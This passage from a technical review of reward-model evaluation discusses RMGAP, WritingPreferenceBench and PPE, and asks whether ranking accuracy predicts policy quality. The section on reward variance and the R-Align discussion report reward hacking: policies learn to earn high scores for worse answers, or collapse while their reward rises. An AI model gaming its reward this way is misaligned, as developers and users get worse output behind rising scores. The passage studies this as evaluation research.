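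Malik and colleagues describe two existing benchmarks that use related edits. RM-Bench varies the style and length of answers to RewardBench's prompts, and reWordBench adds typos and paraphrases. The method depends on the edits not changing the substance, so someone who knows the field has to check them. For example, cutting an answer about warfarin to two sentences can easily remove the caveat that made it correct.

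### When the prompt decides which style is right

Both methods discount style, but some readers need a terse or technical answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can work out from the prompt which style a user wants. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

For each item, language models wrote four answers to the same question. The answers differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels for each. A model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each answer that only that answer would fit. In an item about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, chatty one with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop. Two paraphrases of every prompt test whether the evaluated model's ranking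 depends on wording.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time. It would get 50% of pairs right, pick the best answer for 25% of prompts and be perfectly consistent across paraphrases. Consistency is therefore only useful alongside accuracy. The table gives results in per cent for some of the 24 models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested.

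| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, explicit reward model | 62.7 | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, implicit reward model | 55.4 | 31.1 | 58.8 |

Even the best models picked the wrong answer about half the time. The implicit model was about as consistent as the best explicit one but much less accurate, which suggests that it often preferred the same answer regardless of the instructions in the prompt. So if a prompt specified the intended reader, such as a patient or a clinician, current models would probably follow that cue only some of the time.

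The benchmark's prompts probably state users' wishes more clearly than real users would, since language models wrote them after seeing the answers. The labels also come from that process rather than from readers choosing the answer they liked, though people checked a 20% sample. Zhou and Li don't compare training sources, so we can't tell from the low scores whether preference pairs from another domain would help. Testing the models from the four-model design on RMGAP would answer that.

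Correctness also should not decide which piece of creative writing is better. Four conventional reward models averaged close to chance on WritingPreferenceBench, the test set from *Beyond Correctness*. Eleven trained annotators scored its stories, speeches, advertisements and other pieces from 0 to 3 for creativity and craft. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better piece and the scores differed by at least one point.

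The benchmark controls for other qualities less tightly than its description suggests. Although the paper calls the pairs length-matched, the preferred English pieces average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long preferred pieces account for much of the difference. Under the scoring guide, annotators can also mark a piece down for being in the wrong language or following a rigid template, so some rejected pieces may be faulty rather than merely dull.

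The paper also reports large differences between genres, with one conventional model scoring 18% on Chinese poetry and another 82%. Those percentages fit 2 and 9 correct out of 11 poems, and a model that guessed would get a score at least that extreme about once in 15 tries. The overall figures are more reliable. On the 1,200 English pairs, a conventional 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.6%, clearly above chance and about the same as a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing first (62.5%). The paper's conclusion that judging taste requires written reasoning therefore rests mainly on one model, which scored 81.8%.

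None of these results measures a transfer gap, because no reward model in the paper was trained on creative writing. The low scores could mean that general preference data transfers poorly to taste in writing, or that such taste is hard to predict with any training data. Comparing these scores with those of a reward model trained only on creative writing preferences would distinguish the two explanations.

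### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

All these tests measure how well a reward model ranks existing answers, but most developers want a reward model so they can get better answers from a policy. The evidence that ranking accuracy predicts better answers is fairly good for best-of-N sampling and mixed for policy training.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most realistic test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the PPE benchmarks. They used each of nine reward models to choose a preferred and a rejected answer from 16 samples for each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's choices. Arena users compared the resulting policies in 12,190 votes. A reward model's pairwise accuracy on earlier Arena votes best predicted its policy's standing, with a correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores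 correlated negatively with standing.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also chose this measure from many candidates because it did well, which tends to inflate its correlation. The accuracy test, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Arena, so the result supports testing a reward model on the users it will serve, but it provides little evidence about whether accuracy in one domain predicts a policy's quality in another.

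The outcome correlated slightly more strongly with a reward model's accuracy on its weakest category (0.80) than with its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. A developer who adds general data to a medical reward model should therefore report accuracy for each kind of medical request, since average accuracy can rise while accuracy on prescriptions or emergencies falls.

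Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which each model chose among 16 answers to each question on mathematics, code, facts and other subjects. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Scores on the mathematics part predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with the reinforcement learning method PPO. Before this training, the policy scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Reward models that shared the policy's base model and training prompts all raised that score to around 60, though their own scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. When either the base model or the prompts differed, the policy's results dropped sharply, even with reward models that had top benchmark scores.

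One of those failures involved poor transfer that accuracy didn't reveal. Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs beat those trained only on Tulu's on the benchmark average, yet they did badly when PPO used Tulu's prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own base model and data rather than use the finished model.

Razin and colleagues offer one reason why a reward model's accuracy can fail to predict how well it trains a policy. The model may rank every answer correctly but give the policy's likely answers almost the same score. Reward variance measures how spread out the scores of the policy's answers are, as the average squared distance from their mean. Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same ranking as 1, 0 and −1, but their variance is 10,000 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve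 by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

To test this, they added a reward model that ranked answers perfectly but gave them scores that were close together. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the reward models they compared, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

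The squeezed model is an artificial extreme that contributes to the negative correlation with accuracy. The advantage of less accurate models was also limited to short training runs. With longer training, their benefit levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the policy learned to earn high scores for worse answers. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's scores the most but did not improve true quality as much, because the model was inaccurate.

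Reward variance could matter when a reward model trained on general preference data is used in a specialised field. The model might score helpful answers far above useless ones but give nearly equal scores to competent medical answers. Despite these small gaps, it could work well in best-of-N sampling, which uses only the ranking. Variance also depends on the policy that produces the answers, so a developer has to measure it on answers from the policy they plan to use.

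High average accuracy can also hide a single disastrous error. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of 1,000 answers, and a reward model ranks them all correctly except for the worst, which it puts first. About 0.2% of random pairs include that answer, so pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-16 sampling would return it for 1.6% of requests and best-of-1,000 for 63%, while policy training with a weak enough penalty would produce it nearly always. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, therefore grows with optimisation in this example, while the measured error stays at about 0.2%. Such errors are more likely to go unnoticed when the domain changes, because the source data may contain nothing like the bad answer.

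Other experiments also found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce different policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* only a weak positive link between accuracy and policy performance in a simulated setting, and its strength depended on how they measured accuracy. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges that write out their reasoning had similar scores on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other collapsed on general, science, code and instruction-following tasks even as its reward kept rising.

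Better measures may narrow the gap between a reward model's test score and the quality of the policy trained with it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by the harm it would do in training. This usually predicts a policy's quality better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests preferences that differ between users, and reports that its scores correlate better with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

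Best-of-N sampling is the direct test of transfer that needs the fewest resources. One policy writes 16 answers to each target prompt, each of the four reward models scores them, and clinicians compare the top-scored answers without knowing which model scored them highest. The clinicians need to read only the prompts where the top-scored answers differ. If the developer plans to train a policy, it then has to do a short training run with each reward model and have clinicians judge the new answers.
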